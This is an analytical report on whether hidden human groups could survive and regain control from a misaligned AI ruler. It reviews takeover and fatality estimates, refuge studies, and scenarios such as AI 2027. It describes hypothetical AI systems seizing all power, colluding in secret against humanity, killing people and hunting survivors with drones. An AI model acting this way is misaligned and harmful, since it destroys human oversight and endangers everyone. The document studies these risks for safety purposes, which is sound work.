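# Whether small hidden human groups could regain power from an AI ruler

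## What the question asks

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems, pursuing goals people would not endorse, take control of the world from humanity. Writers on AI risk mostly ask how that could happen and how to prevent it. A separate question is whether a few small groups of people who stayed out of reach, or their descendants, could ever regain control after a takeover, or could only keep the species alive.

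The question is what would have to be true for the great-grandchildren of a small hidden group to govern the world again after an AI takeover. One such group might be three hundred people living in a remote mountain valley ten years after the takeover. They grow barley and potatoes, keep goats, and mend their tools with scrap they carried in. Another group of about the same size might live in a deep shelter, on stored food and a small generator. Everywhere else, AI systems run the mines, ports, power stations, satellites and armies. Nobody has come for the people in the valley.

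No AI holds power of this kind today, but Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI on human ratings and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Speaking as a private citizen, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than 1% in an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Two months earlier he had warned in writing of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" (quoted in Gibbs 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). The loss would not be irreversible if hidden survivors could regain power.

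### The ruler and the enclave

An *AI ruler* is a misaligned AI, or a group of them acting together, that holds effectively all military and economic power on Earth. A misaligned AI has goals that differ from the ones its makers intended. Christiano's definition of a takeover, given in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), describes this degree of power. The AI systems "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now, and anyone who tried to stop them, including the US president, would do about as well as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. A takeover need not kill everyone. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he counts a takeover as the end of human self-determination even if they live.

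The words "acting together" exclude some bad futures. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which firms, governments and cultural institutions gradually hand tasks to AI because it does them better, until people can no longer "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". This could happen without any AI plotting it. Such a world might have no ruler for a hidden group to overthrow, only an economy that no longer needs people. If the AI systems in that economy later began to defend their position jointly, they would amount to an AI ruler, and a hidden group would face the same problem as after a sudden coup.

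*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. This report uses a slightly looser definition, in which a *superintelligence* is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including strategy and engineering. The ruler might not meet that standard when it takes power, since a very large number of merely competent systems could perhaps win through numbers alone. But it would be surprising if it still fell short after ten years with no rivals and control of every chip factory on the planet. The *capability gap* is the difference between the ruler and the survivors in knowledge, production, force and speed. It probably widens with every year the survivors spend growing food.

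The people in the valley form an *enclave*, a small group living outside the AI ruler's control. An enclave can arise by luck of geography, or it can begin in a *refuge*, a place designed in advance to help people survive a global catastrophe and to aid recovery afterwards. This report distinguishes an enclave's persistence from reversal, because an enclave could persist for ten thousand years without bringing reversal any closer. *Persistence* is the enclave's survival over many generations, whether or not it gains any power. *Reversal* is humanity's return to meaningful control over its future.

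### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

Public debate tends to use the phrase "the end of humanity" for several different disasters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three of them. The paper is a conceptual analysis that assigns no probabilities and makes no forecasts, but its definitions are strict enough to use.

*Human extinction* means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A catastrophe that killed billions but left survivors would not be extinction. Even if too few people survived to have children, humans would not, strictly, be extinct until the last of them died. Humans are therefore not extinct as long as somebody in the valley is alive, though Sienicki and Sienicki add that a population's survival at one date does not guarantee its survival at a later one.

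*Irreversible civilizational collapse* leaves people alive but permanently removes their capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilization. A civilization can recover without reproducing today's institutions or machines. A collapse can also last for centuries and still be reversible. Three hundred herders with no way to smelt iron are living in a collapsed civilization, but the collapse is irreversible only if their descendants could never restore a viable one.

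*Permanent human disempowerment* is the outcome closest to Christiano's warning. *Disempowerment* is humanity's loss of meaningful influence over its long-term future, which can happen even if billions of people are healthy and well fed. Sienicki and Sienicki count the loss as permanent only if there is also "the permanent absence of realistic means to restore" that influence, so a finite interruption of control does not qualify, however severe.

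That clause gives the valley its importance. Suppose every living human were in a city that the AI ruler ran and watched. The argument that humanity had lost its future for good would be fairly short. Now add three hundred people whom the ruler does not control, and the argument has a gap in it, because somebody has to show that these people are not a realistic means of restoration. If they are one, humanity has suffered a terrible and perhaps very long defeat that is still short of permanent. If they are not, the valley has saved the species from extinction and left it disempowered. (How slim a chance can still count as "realistic" is a further matter, and partly one of values.)

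Sienicki and Sienicki insist that failure to recover by a given date, however late, does not prove that the loss of influence is permanent. A claim of permanence must explain why the routes to recovery would stay closed. After two centuries of AI rule, the valley's inhabitants would know that reversal is hard, but little about whether it is impossible. Sienicki and Sienicki write *H*<sub>agency</sub> for the influence that humans have at a given time, on a notional scale from 0 to 1, and *Q*<sub>agency</sub> for the probability, given the hazardous process, that humans avoid losing their influence permanently. The disagreement is entirely about *Q*<sub>agency</sub>, since nobody would dispute that *H*<sub>agency</sub> is close to zero ten years after a takeover.

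*H*<sub>agency</sub> is low in the valley, even though the three hundred choose their own leaders, divide their own land and answer to no machine. Sienicki and Sienicki tie meaningful agency to the practical ability to shape consequential objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern what AI does. The villagers can do none of this. If the ruler decided to flood the valley for a reservoir, they would have no way to challenge the decision. As long as the harvest holds, they do escape what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. Their self-government is worth having, but it falls well short of reversal. The same is true of a much larger territory if its borders last only as long as the ruler chooses to respect them.

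### Hidden or tolerated

There are two different explanations for why the AI ruler has not acted against the enclave of three hundred people. The enclave may be *hidden*, meaning the ruler does not know it exists. Or it may be *tolerated*, meaning the ruler knows about it but does not act because the group is harmless, too much trouble to remove, or mildly interesting.

The tolerated case is easy to overlook because stories about survivors are nearly always about hiding. It may be the more likely case for people who already live in remote places, since their whereabouts are on record. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* notes that an AI might not go out of its way to target such populations because they would pose no threat, at least as long as they did not start rebuilding civilization. A tolerated enclave is therefore safe because it is weak, and every step towards reversal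 makes it less safe. A hidden enclave does not depend on toleration, but it has to stay unseen, and industrial equipment such as a furnace is harder to hide than livestock.

The valley's inhabitants cannot tell the two cases apart. Ten quiet years could mean that the ruler never found them, or that it found them in the first week and lost interest. They might therefore build a plan on secrecy they do not have. In either case, a ruler rebuilding the planet for its own purposes could also make the valley unlivable without considering who lives there.

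### The case for reversal, premise by premise

Anyone who thinks that small groups could restore human control is committed to something like the following chain.

1. Some people escape the takeover.
2. They last for generations.
3. They keep or rebuild advanced technology.
4. They do so without the ruler stopping them.
5. They defeat the ruler.

There is an alternative last step:

- (5*) They outlast the ruler.

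Each premise presupposes the ones before it. A group cannot last for generations if nobody escaped, and it cannot rebuild industry after it has died out. So the probability of reversal by victory is a product of conditional probabilities, where the upright bar reads "given":

P(victory) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4)

The product falls quickly when several factors are uncertain. To illustrate, if each of the five factors is one half, the result is 1 in 32, or about 3%. Even if each is a fairly confident 80%, the result is only 33%. The product can never be larger than its smallest factor. Someone who grants the first four premises but gives the enclave a one-in-a-thousand chance of beating the ruler must put the whole at no more than one in a thousand, and better evidence about crops or genetics cannot raise that limit.

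The formula is also easy to misuse. A critic who guesses at each premise separately and multiplies the guesses can get a misleadingly small number, because the later factors assume success in the earlier ones. If a group had rebuilt an industrial economy over a century and the ruler had done nothing, that would be strong evidence that the ruler is inattentive, damaged or far less capable than expected, and the estimated chance of defeating it should rise. The dependence can also lower the enclave's chances. Small, poor, scattered groups are better placed to escape and lie low, but advanced technology favours large populations with many specialists, who dig mines, burn fuel and trade. Enclaves that satisfy premises (1) and (2) are therefore badly placed for (3), and success at (3) makes (4) harder.

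If there are many enclaves, only one has to succeed. Ten groups with a 3% chance each would have about a 26% chance of at least one success if their chances were independent, but they aren't, because all ten face the same ruler. Having more enclaves helps a great deal with premise (2), because bad weather or a failed harvest in one valley leaves the other nine untouched. It doesn't help if no human group could beat a superintelligence. It could even hurt, if the discovery of one group prompted the ruler to look for more.

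The premises also differ in the kind of evidence available. Premises (2) and (3) rest partly on observation, because biologists have measured what happens to small populations and historians have records of societies that lost or regained technologies. Nobody has observed an AI ruler, so claims about its vigilance, strength or lifespan are inferred from general arguments, from today's much weaker systems, or from human conflicts that may be poor analogies. Premises (4), (5) and (5*) depend almost entirely on such inference, as does much of (1).

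The enclave might instead outlast the ruler, which could break down, destroy itself in a conflict among its parts, or leave. The group would then have nobody to defeat, and it could perhaps do without premise (3) altogether, since outliving the ruler doesn't take engineering skill. Premise (4) would require less, because the group would only have to avoid being killed, rather than build factories undisturbed. But premise (2) would require more, because "for generations" would mean "for longer than the ruler", which could be forty years or forty thousand. The Earth would also have to be habitable after the ruler had gone.

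This would count as reversal in one sense, because a few hundred farmers on an empty planet would have no one ruling them and would control their own future again. But under Sienicki and Sienicki's definitions, a people can escape one permanent loss and still suffer another. If the farmers' descendants never regained the capacity for a viable civilization, humanity would have gone from disempowerment to irreversible collapse. Rebuilding technology would therefore still matter, but it would happen after the ruler's end, with no one trying to prevent it and no deadline except the ordinary hazards of being a small population.

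The routes can also combine. A group that could never have defeated the ruler at full strength might overthrow it once it had decayed. A ruler might also hand power back unprompted, because its goals had changed or because it had once promised to. That would also be a reversal, but the ruler would have caused it, and people living in its cities could receive power as easily as people hiding from it.

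## Whether an AI takeover would leave hidden survivors

For hidden groups to regain power, some people must first escape the takeover, and geography would help them. Humans live on ice, in deserts, on small islands and at high altitude. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe that ended the species would have to reach virtually all of them and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. The paper adds that some conceivable catastrophes are that large.

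### How hard it is to kill everyone

The most direct test of this idea is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which the American research institute RAND published in May 2025. In it, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains their reasoning in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*: people are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed" for an AI to wipe out with any tool it might have. The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and a collapse that left survivors did not count as extinction.

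Vermeer and colleagues considered three scenarios. In the first, an AI somehow launches all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads. Vermeer expects some people would survive, because people live too far apart for the explosions to reach them all, there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. The other two scenarios are an engineered pandemic and a deliberate heating of the planet far beyond what carbon dioxide could cause.

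RAND examined the hypothesis that AI can't kill everyone in three scenarios, and it held up fully only in the nuclear one. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report's verdicts on all three. On pandemics, the team could not determine whether extinction was likely and could not rule it out. On heating, they found "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though they could not say what an AI would add to the threat. The study therefore does not prove that AI can't kill everyone, although some may cite it as proof.

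The study gives good reason to think that extinction would take a lot of deliberate work. Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks that even a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An AI that wanted to kill everyone would have to go after the communities that had isolated themselves. The report concludes that extinction is not plausible in the three scenarios "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome".

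Whether the 800,000 survivors would be scattered or grouped together depends on why they survived. If survival were a matter of individual luck, such as inherited resistance to the disease, the survivors would live wherever people live now. A city of a million would have about a hundred of them, and a village of three hundred would have only a 3% chance of containing even one. They would be strangers to one another, in places that an AI ruler would have good reason to occupy. Three hundred neighbours with a herd of goats would survive together only if the disease never reached them. That depends on isolation, which the calculation leaves out. Even then, as the RAND team warned, a small remnant would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe.

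### When the AI already rules

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI could exterminate humanity only if it met four conditions. It would have to have that objective, control the key physical systems, be able to win human help while hiding its actions, and keep running after its human maintainers were dead.

An AI ruler already has most of what is on this list, and only the objective is in doubt. It controls the physical systems, can run them without people, and no longer needs human help or has to hide from anyone who could stop it. The practical obstacles RAND describes therefore apply much more to an AI still gaining power than to one that has ruled for ten years.

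Within about a month, critics of the study made the related objection that conquerors seldom have to kill everybody. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants. An AI could take power in a similar way. If it then wanted everyone dead, it could take as long as it liked and use any method, including ones that nobody at RAND had considered. A sceptical reader replied that the critics should have described a method that works, since even a very capable machine has a limited set of tools. The reader added that RAND had deliberately restricted itself to extinction.

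The critics are more convincing about people under the ruler's control. But the Dutch surrender worked because the Netherlands had a government that could surrender on behalf of people whose whereabouts the conqueror knew, so the comparison doesn't apply to a group the conqueror has never found. The ruler's advantage over such a group is that it can keep looking.

### Why an AI might kill, and why it might not bother

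Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, gives the fullest set of estimates of what the ruler would likely do to humans. Redwood Research studies how to use AI systems safely when nobody can be sure of their goals. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, which closely matches the AI ruler in this report. He guesses that such a takeover would kill about 50% of people in expectation and would have about a 25% chance of causing literal human extinction.

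Greenblatt gives three reasons an AI might kill large numbers of people. Killing them might help it win or keep power afterwards. Its industrial expansion might kill them as a side effect, for instance by boiling the oceans or taking the biosphere apart for material. Or it might want people dead, or want to alter them so drastically that the change amounts to death.

Industrial expansion contributes most to Greenblatt's estimate of extinction risk. He thinks an AI with effectively all power and no motive to keep humans alive would end up killing all of them. But even a slight motive might save them, because sparing them would take so little. Keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Nearly everything the AI could ever use lies beyond the Earth, so Greenblatt estimates that the delay would lose it well under one billionth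 of its eventual resources. Paul Christiano arrived at a similar range, between a billionth and a trillionth, in a comment on Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano says human societies would willingly spend far more than that on all sorts of things, including creatures they mostly don't care about.

So a very slight preference for human survival could be enough. Greenblatt gives about 85% to the AI having one. It might care a little itself, or expect some other power, such as aliens it meets later, to reward it for sparing people. He then allows a 20% chance that a slight preference fails to save them. The AI might be impatient. Several AIs might be racing each other, so that none could afford the delay. Or sparing people might be such a low priority that no AI ever got round to it. Multiplying the two gives

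0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68,

or roughly a 70% chance that a slight preference exists and suffices. Stronger preferences, and AIs that don't want to expand quickly, improve the odds a little more. He ends with a 15% chance of extinction from industrial expansion. An active wish to kill adds about 4 percentage points, and killing to gain or hold power adds about 5 in the worlds that remain, which brings him to roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die. This adds another quarter of humanity, near enough, to the expected toll and gives the total of about half.

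No measurement supports the 85%, and the result is very sensitive to it. One commenter on the notes accepted the general argument but put the chance of an AI caring even a little at no more than 10–15%. Using 15% instead lowers the chance that a slight preference exists and suffices from about 70% to 12%. Extinction would then be the likely outcome, given Greenblatt's own view of what an uncaring AI would do.

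### Whether a takeover could stop halfway

Greenblatt's average of 50% could describe many worlds in which about half of humanity dies, or a mixture of worlds in which nearly everyone lives and worlds in which nearly everyone dies. John-Clark Levin, who published a reply in 2026, expects the mixture, mainly because he thinks people would fight back. If the oceans were about to boil, humans would resist desperately. Either they would defeat the AI early, or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. He sees few stable situations in which an AI kills billions and then lets the rest live, because the survivors would have to cause it almost no inconvenience.

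Levin adds that societies tend to limit the damage until their defences fail, and that deaths then rise suddenly. Hospitals limit deaths in a pandemic until too many patients arrive at once, and an army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until the army loses. He also compares a takeover with plane crashes, since about half of fatal airliner accidents kill everyone aboard and only a small minority kill an intermediate share of the passengers.

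The plane analogy fits hidden survivors poorly because passengers share one fuselage and meet the same impact at the same moment, while the RAND argument relies on humans being spread over a whole planet. Levin answers that an AI whose power grew exponentially might soon be able to kill humanity many times over. That would reduce the protection that distance gives. But his point about resistance leaves some room for a tiny group to survive. Three hundred herders would cause an AI ruler very little inconvenience, and if it had never noticed them, it would not be deciding whether to let them live.

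Levin's overall forecast gives 29% to outright extinction or a tiny fraction of humans kept in zoo-like conditions, 8% to an AI killing between 1% and 99% of people, and 63% to deaths below 1%. These figures are not conditional on a takeover. The 63% includes futures in which no AI ever takes power, so it would be a mistake to read it as a more hopeful version of Greenblatt's estimate. The figure to set beside Greenblatt's 50% is Levin's expected death toll given a takeover, which is around 89%. The arithmetic works if the takeovers are the 29% and the 8%, and if about half of humanity dies in the intermediate cases:

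(0.29 + 0.04) / 0.37 ≈ 0.89

If Levin reached his figures that way, the cluster of futures with few deaths contains only futures without a takeover, and nearly four in five takeovers end in extinction or a captive remnant. But his 29% combines those two outcomes, so we can't tell from it how often anyone survives.

Another commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* gave separate odds for near-extinction and extinction. The commenter first roughly estimated that, given a takeover, there was a 50% chance of the AI killing more than 99% of people, and that if it did, there was a two in three chance of it killing everyone. Those odds imply about a 17% chance that some people survive, but fewer than about 80 million. The commenter later lowered the chance of more than 99% dying to perhaps 20%. These are one person's guesses, and the revision shows how loosely they were held. They also don't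 cover whether the survivors would be in hiding or in custody.

### Clever antagonists

In the post, Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a reason for an AI ruler to kill people that doesn't depend on what their bodies or land are worth. Humans who have just built one superintelligence might build another. He grants that humans alone might stand no chance against the ruler, but says another superintelligence could be a real problem for it. He thinks getting rid of people sounds much easier than monitoring them well enough to catch every attempt while they try to subvert the monitoring.

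Christiano replied that he thinks even a moderately advanced civilization could bring the chance of serious trouble from humans well below one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter added that several superintelligent guards for every living person would take few resources compared with the energy that keeps the person alive. Christiano still put the chance that a takeover kills billions at around 50%, but for other reasons. Of these, he found conflict between AI systems the most likely to end humanity, since a lead of a few days in such a conflict could decide who gets the resources. A weak AI might also kill people because it had no other way to be sure of its position. Or an AI might have a goal that is incompatible with people, such as turning the Earth into a giant datacenter.

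Soares agreed with more of this than the tone of the exchange suggests. He said that he had not thought much about the question, that his post was about an AI wholly indifferent to humanity, and that he was not confidently ruling out some small future for humans. But he thought humanity was unlikely to survive in the solar system at a permanently low level of technology. He also doubted that AIs would fight each other for long, because he thinks one could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

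Christiano's reply seems right about people the ruler already holds. If guarding them takes almost no resources, the ruler has no need to kill them. But it can't guard people it hasn't found, so for a ruler that worries about rivals, an undiscovered group is a worse problem than a city of ten million under constant watch. The ruler could search for the group, or it could watch for the things any rival AI would need, such as chip factories and a large supply of electricity. If it only watched for these, the valley's herders could live undisturbed for as long as they remained herders. Soares's argument therefore applies more strongly to hidden groups than to known ones, though how much more depends on whether the ruler thinks a search is worthwhile.

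### Bunkers and submarines

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a well-known scenario, describes a search for hidden survivors in half a sentence. In the darker of its two endings, the American and Chinese AIs secretly make a deal against humanity and merge into a successor called Consensus-1. By early 2030, its robot economy has filled large parts of the ocean and begun to spread into inhabited areas. Consensus-1 builds around people for about three months, then decides that they are in the way and kills almost everyone with biological weapons. The few survivors, such as "preppers in bunkers, sailors on submarines", are "mopped up by drones".

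Kokotajlo and colleagues don't explain how the drones find a submarine, or how long the search takes. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than a hundred people for the wider scenario, but they compare guessing the strategy of such an AI with predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The passage is therefore weak evidence that a search would succeed, and is more useful for showing the conditions in which one would happen. Consensus-1 has armies of drones and factories on the prairies and the icecaps before it kills anyone, so its machines are already spreading through the remote places where people might hide.

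Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the biological catastrophe is "far from the slam-dunk" that the scenario makes of it. If humans also had the powers that AI brings, they might well survive the first attack or prevent it. This objection concerns whether the takeover would succeed. If it did succeed anyway, the people in the bunkers would face an AI that had beaten humanity's best defences.

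### Spared or overlooked

Most of these estimates concern people living in the open, whom the ruler knows about and decides to kill or spare. Greenblatt's 75% chance of avoiding extinction therefore can't be used as the chance that a hidden group survives. He notes that an AI with a slight wish to keep humans alive might still boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people in a shelter. Scanning people's brains and running them as software would take even fewer resources, and Greenblatt counts this as survival if they would consent to it. In both cases, humanity would avoid extinction even if nobody lived outside the ruler's control.

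His three reasons for killing affect hidden people differently from known ones. The table shows what seems to follow from each reason, with an extra row for a ruler with little interest in expanding on Earth.

| What the ruler does | People it knows about | People it has not noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Kills to win or keep power | Many may die, especially if the ruler is weak | May live, if neither the weapons nor a search reaches them |
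| Expands industry everywhere but cares slightly about humans | May live in a shelter or reserve | Probably die when their surroundings become unlivable |
| Expands industry everywhere and does not care | Die | Die, perhaps later |
| Wants people dead | Die | Live until a search finds them |
| Expands slowly on Earth, or not at all | May live | May live |

Hiding helps people against a ruler that hunts them, but it can be a disadvantage under one that is mildly kind. A ruler that means to ruin the biosphere but spare humanity can move people to safety only if it knows about them, so herders hidden in a valley would be left behind. If the herders are tolerated rather than hidden, they belong in the middle column.

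None of these writers gives a probability that some groups would stay hidden. It seems likely that some people would be out of reach in the first weeks of almost any takeover, given how widely humans live. Lasting ten years would be much harder if factories were spreading over the planet, and according to Greenblatt, an AI with all the power would spread them unless it cared about people or had no interest in growth. An enclave still undiscovered after ten years would be some evidence that the ruler is slow to expand, careless, or busy with a rival. That would mildly support the later premises, but only in the worlds where the enclave exists.

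## What refuge studies say about hostile opponents

The herders in the valley escaped by luck. Refuge researchers ask whether planning could improve people's chances. Most of their work concerns asteroids, nuclear war and disease, and its few remarks about AI are short and mostly discouraging.

### The case for a small shelter

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), gave refuges a mathematical rationale. He starts from the observation that for many kinds of disaster, severe events become rarer according to a power law:

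P(S > s) = k s<sup>−α</sup>

Here S is the severity of a disaster, s is any threshold, and k and α are constants. A small α means huge disasters are fairly common compared with minor ones. Hanson uses an α of 0.41 for deaths in war. When α is below one, most of the expected deaths come from the few largest events. But no war on record has killed most of humanity, so he has to guess the shape of the curve for disasters that large.

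He compares two guesses. In the first, everyone is about equally vulnerable, so the death toll simply equals the severity until nobody is left. Almost any disaster would then leave either a large population or no one at all, and the figures for war would imply roughly a one in a thousand chance of extinction each year. In the second, people differ a lot in their ability to survive, because some live far away, have large stores or are unusually healthy. If T is the total population and D is the number killed, Hanson's formula for this case is

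1/D = 1/S + 1/T.

The number left alive is therefore T²/(S + T), which shrinks slowly as S grows. To cut eight billion people to a hundred, a disaster would need about 80 million times the severity that would kill everyone under the first guess. Hanson puts the yearly chance of fewer than a hundred survivors at one in 500,000.

Refuges are worthwhile only under the second guess. If everyone is equally vulnerable, a disaster will almost never leave humanity just short of the number it needs, so a shelter for a hundred people will almost never make the difference. Hanson imagined secret rooms deep in a mine, with supplies, a way to watch the surface and a way to block the entrance. A hundred people can't run an industrial society, so he suggested staffing the refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers. They could take turns living there and spend the rest of their time in a protected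 region outside, keeping their skills fresh. He thought their descendants might return to today's level within 20,000 years, a delay he thought hardly matters on a cosmic scale.

In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, Matheny (2007) took up Hanson's suggestion and argued that refuges on Earth might be more cost-effective than refuges in space. Governments had bunkers for their leaders, but he knew of no refuge that was self-sufficient, remote and permanently occupied.

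In *Existential Risks* (2014), the philosopher Karim Jebari sketched a refuge based on the engineering idea of safety barriers. Engineers expect complex systems to fail in ways nobody has foreseen, so they add independent layers of protection. Jebari's barrier is an underground shelter for about 150 people, far from any city, with a small nuclear reactor, indoor farms and provisions for at least a few decades. A crew would live there at all times, because a disease with a long incubation period could infect people before they knew they needed shelter. Ordinary citizens would be drafted at random to serve for about a year, much like jury duty. Jebari compares the shelter's cost to that of a large nuclear submarine, about $2 billion, and allows that it might be ten times as much.

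To protect the refuge from enemies, Jebari wants the occupants to be able to seal the doors from inside and the location to be a state secret. But the people he expects to try to get in are desperate refugees, some of them infectious, and hostile groups from the ruined cities. Hanson also wanted secrecy as a defence against looters.

### Beckstead's test

The most careful criticism of these proposals came from Nick Beckstead, in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015). He treats building a refuge as a bet that three conditions will all hold:

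1. A global catastrophe happens.
2. The people in the refuge survive it.
3. They have advantages over other survivors, which let them help civilization recover when the others could not do so alone.

The third condition is demanding because the world already has many accidental refuges. Switzerland has 300,000 communal bunkers, with room for its whole population and about 4.5 months of food. The United States spent billions of dollars during the Cold War on bunkers to keep its government running. One private company had built 1,100 shelters by 2010 and estimated that 10,000 people had access to them. American nuclear submarines carry crews of over 100 and can stay underwater for more than 90 days. Over 100 "largely uncontacted" peoples already live without modern technology. Some of these refuges would be poor places to restart the species, such as Mount Weather, an American government bunker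 that began as an all-male facility.

Beckstead then asks which of the catastrophes proposed by other writers a refuge could help with. He calls some *overkill* because the people in the refuge would die too, as in a physics accident that destroyed the planet. Others are *underkill* because enough people, skills and resources would remain without a refuge. He counts earthquakes and hurricanes as underkill, disagreeing with Hanson, who had extended the power law for earthquakes to sizes that the strength of rock rules out. He puts climate change and supernovae in a separate category of catastrophes that damage the environment for so long that waiting underground doesn't solve the problem.

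Advocates of refuges hoped for cases in which the people inside would be the only survivors of a short period of destruction. Beckstead finds two candidates, engineered pandemics and nuclear weapons built to spread long-lasting radiation, and he doubts both. For a pandemic to leave no other survivors, it would have to reach isolated peoples, which would take a special effort. He thinks refuges would be more useful in a global food crisis or a social collapse. Even then, they would hold only a tiny share of the world's food and skills, but that share might be in one isolated place, among people who were already organised.

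Beckstead classes runaway AI as overkill, alongside alien invasion. He explains this in one sentence: such powerful hostile forces "would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors". He also leaves the rise of a totalitarian regime out of the analysis, because he doesn't think "catastrophe" is the natural word for it and thinks refuges would do little to reduce the harm.

An AI ruler falls under both exclusions. It could destroy a shelter during the takeover, and a shelter would do nothing to shorten its rule afterwards. People can wait in a shelter for a nuclear winter to end, but if they waited out a takeover, the AI would still be in power when they came out.

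Beckstead's sentence about AI concerns what such a force could do, and he doesn't discuss whether it would do it. If Greenblatt is roughly right that a takeover would more likely than not leave humans alive, calling it overkill is premature. A bloodless takeover would even look like underkill by Beckstead's measure, since people, skills and machines would all remain, but the ruler would control them. People in an undiscovered refuge, unlike billions of others, would be unsupervised. His third condition might therefore be easier to meet under an AI ruler than after a nuclear war. The second is much harder, because they would have to survive for as long as the ruler lasted.

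### Submarines and islands

*Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) lists what a successful refuge needs. It should be isolated, to keep out the catastrophe and its aftermath, and secret, to keep out other survivors. It should be self-sufficient, so that it can stay isolated, and permanently occupied, so that it is ready whenever disaster strikes. The occupants should be able to monitor the outside world so that they know when to leave. The refuge should also be accessible to people who are still outside when the disaster starts, which conflicts with secrecy.

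The gold standard in refuge studies is *surface independence*, or complete isolation from the Earth's surface. A refuge could achieve it underground, under water or in space, but each option is difficult. An underground refuge must shed its waste heat, and one in space is very expensive unless it can share a mission that is already funded. Any surface-independent refuge needs its own food, from stockpiles, indoor plants or chemical synthesis.

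Alexey Turchin and Brian Patrick Green worked out the underwater version. Turchin and Green, in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, propose converting an American Ohio-class submarine, which has a crew of 155. They would take out its 24 missiles, at 59 tons each, and fill the space with supplies. At 5 kg per person per day, the stores would last

(24 × 59,000 kg) / (155 × 5 kg per day) ≈ 1,827 days,

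or five years. They think five years is also about the longest a submarine could go without an overhaul in port. The longest known stay under water is only three months.

Navies build these submarines to hide, which might help against an AI ruler. Turchin and Green consider stealth less important for natural disasters, though they can imagine cases where it would help. They would paint the submarine yellow to show its peaceful purpose. They might also have it constantly send a signal, which the crew could switch off, so that nobody mistook it for a warship.

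The submarine paper lists malicious artificial superintelligence among the catastrophes that are "always overkill", but it considers a computer virus with some elements of AI survivable, even if the virus turns the world's robots and military drones against people. The attack would end once the machines had exhausted their energy and their capacity to manufacture, and a submarine could wait in a remote part of the ocean until then. Turchin and Green add that most people in AI safety consider superintelligence more probable and more dangerous than the virus.

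Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, are a little more hopeful. They suggest that a hostile AI might decide that hunting down small groups in remote places would take too many resources, as long as those groups posed no immediate risk to its interests. But they add that "over time the AI's risk calculation might change." They also return to the robot mutiny, in which people on an island without robots might go unnoticed until the drones ran out of fuel or ammunition.

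The two papers don't quite agree about superintelligence, and neither gives a calculation for it. Against an AI ruler, the claim about expense is weaker than the warning about changing calculations. A search that would be expensive for a navy might be trivial for an AI that owns the whole economy, and if its factories were spreading over the planet, they would reach most islands anyway. The warning seems sound, since the purpose of a refuge is to rebuild.

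One of the paper's historical examples also suggests that remoteness doesn't protect a refuge from a navy with a reason to search it. Turchin and Green rate Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean, among the best islands for long-term survival. It is about 3,000 km from Réunion, has no airport, and is so far from the main trade routes that a ship is unlikely to arrive by chance. But during the Second World War, the Allies sent cruisers there to check whether Germans were hiding.

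### Refuge research since then

Later refuge research has mostly studied hazards that don't search for survivors. The Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022) describes a case study by Seth Baum and Vanessa Adams, who found that China and Western Australia were successful refuges during the first two years of COVID-19. The finding suggested that a refuge need not be small, exotic or even geographically isolated, which was encouraging for pandemic planning but doesn't help against an opponent that already runs the governments.

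*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent review, draws on 152 documents to assess which regions would cope best with a global catastrophe. It covers seven hazards: nuclear war, impacts from space, volcanic eruptions, cyberattacks, electromagnetic pulses, solar storms and pandemics. People could cause several of these on purpose, but the review does not cover an AI takeover. Australia is plausibly the most resilient country, although nowhere is a complete refuge even from these seven hazards. Many of the strengths the review identifies, such as effective government, trust and a large industrial base, belong to whole societies, which an AI ruler would already control.

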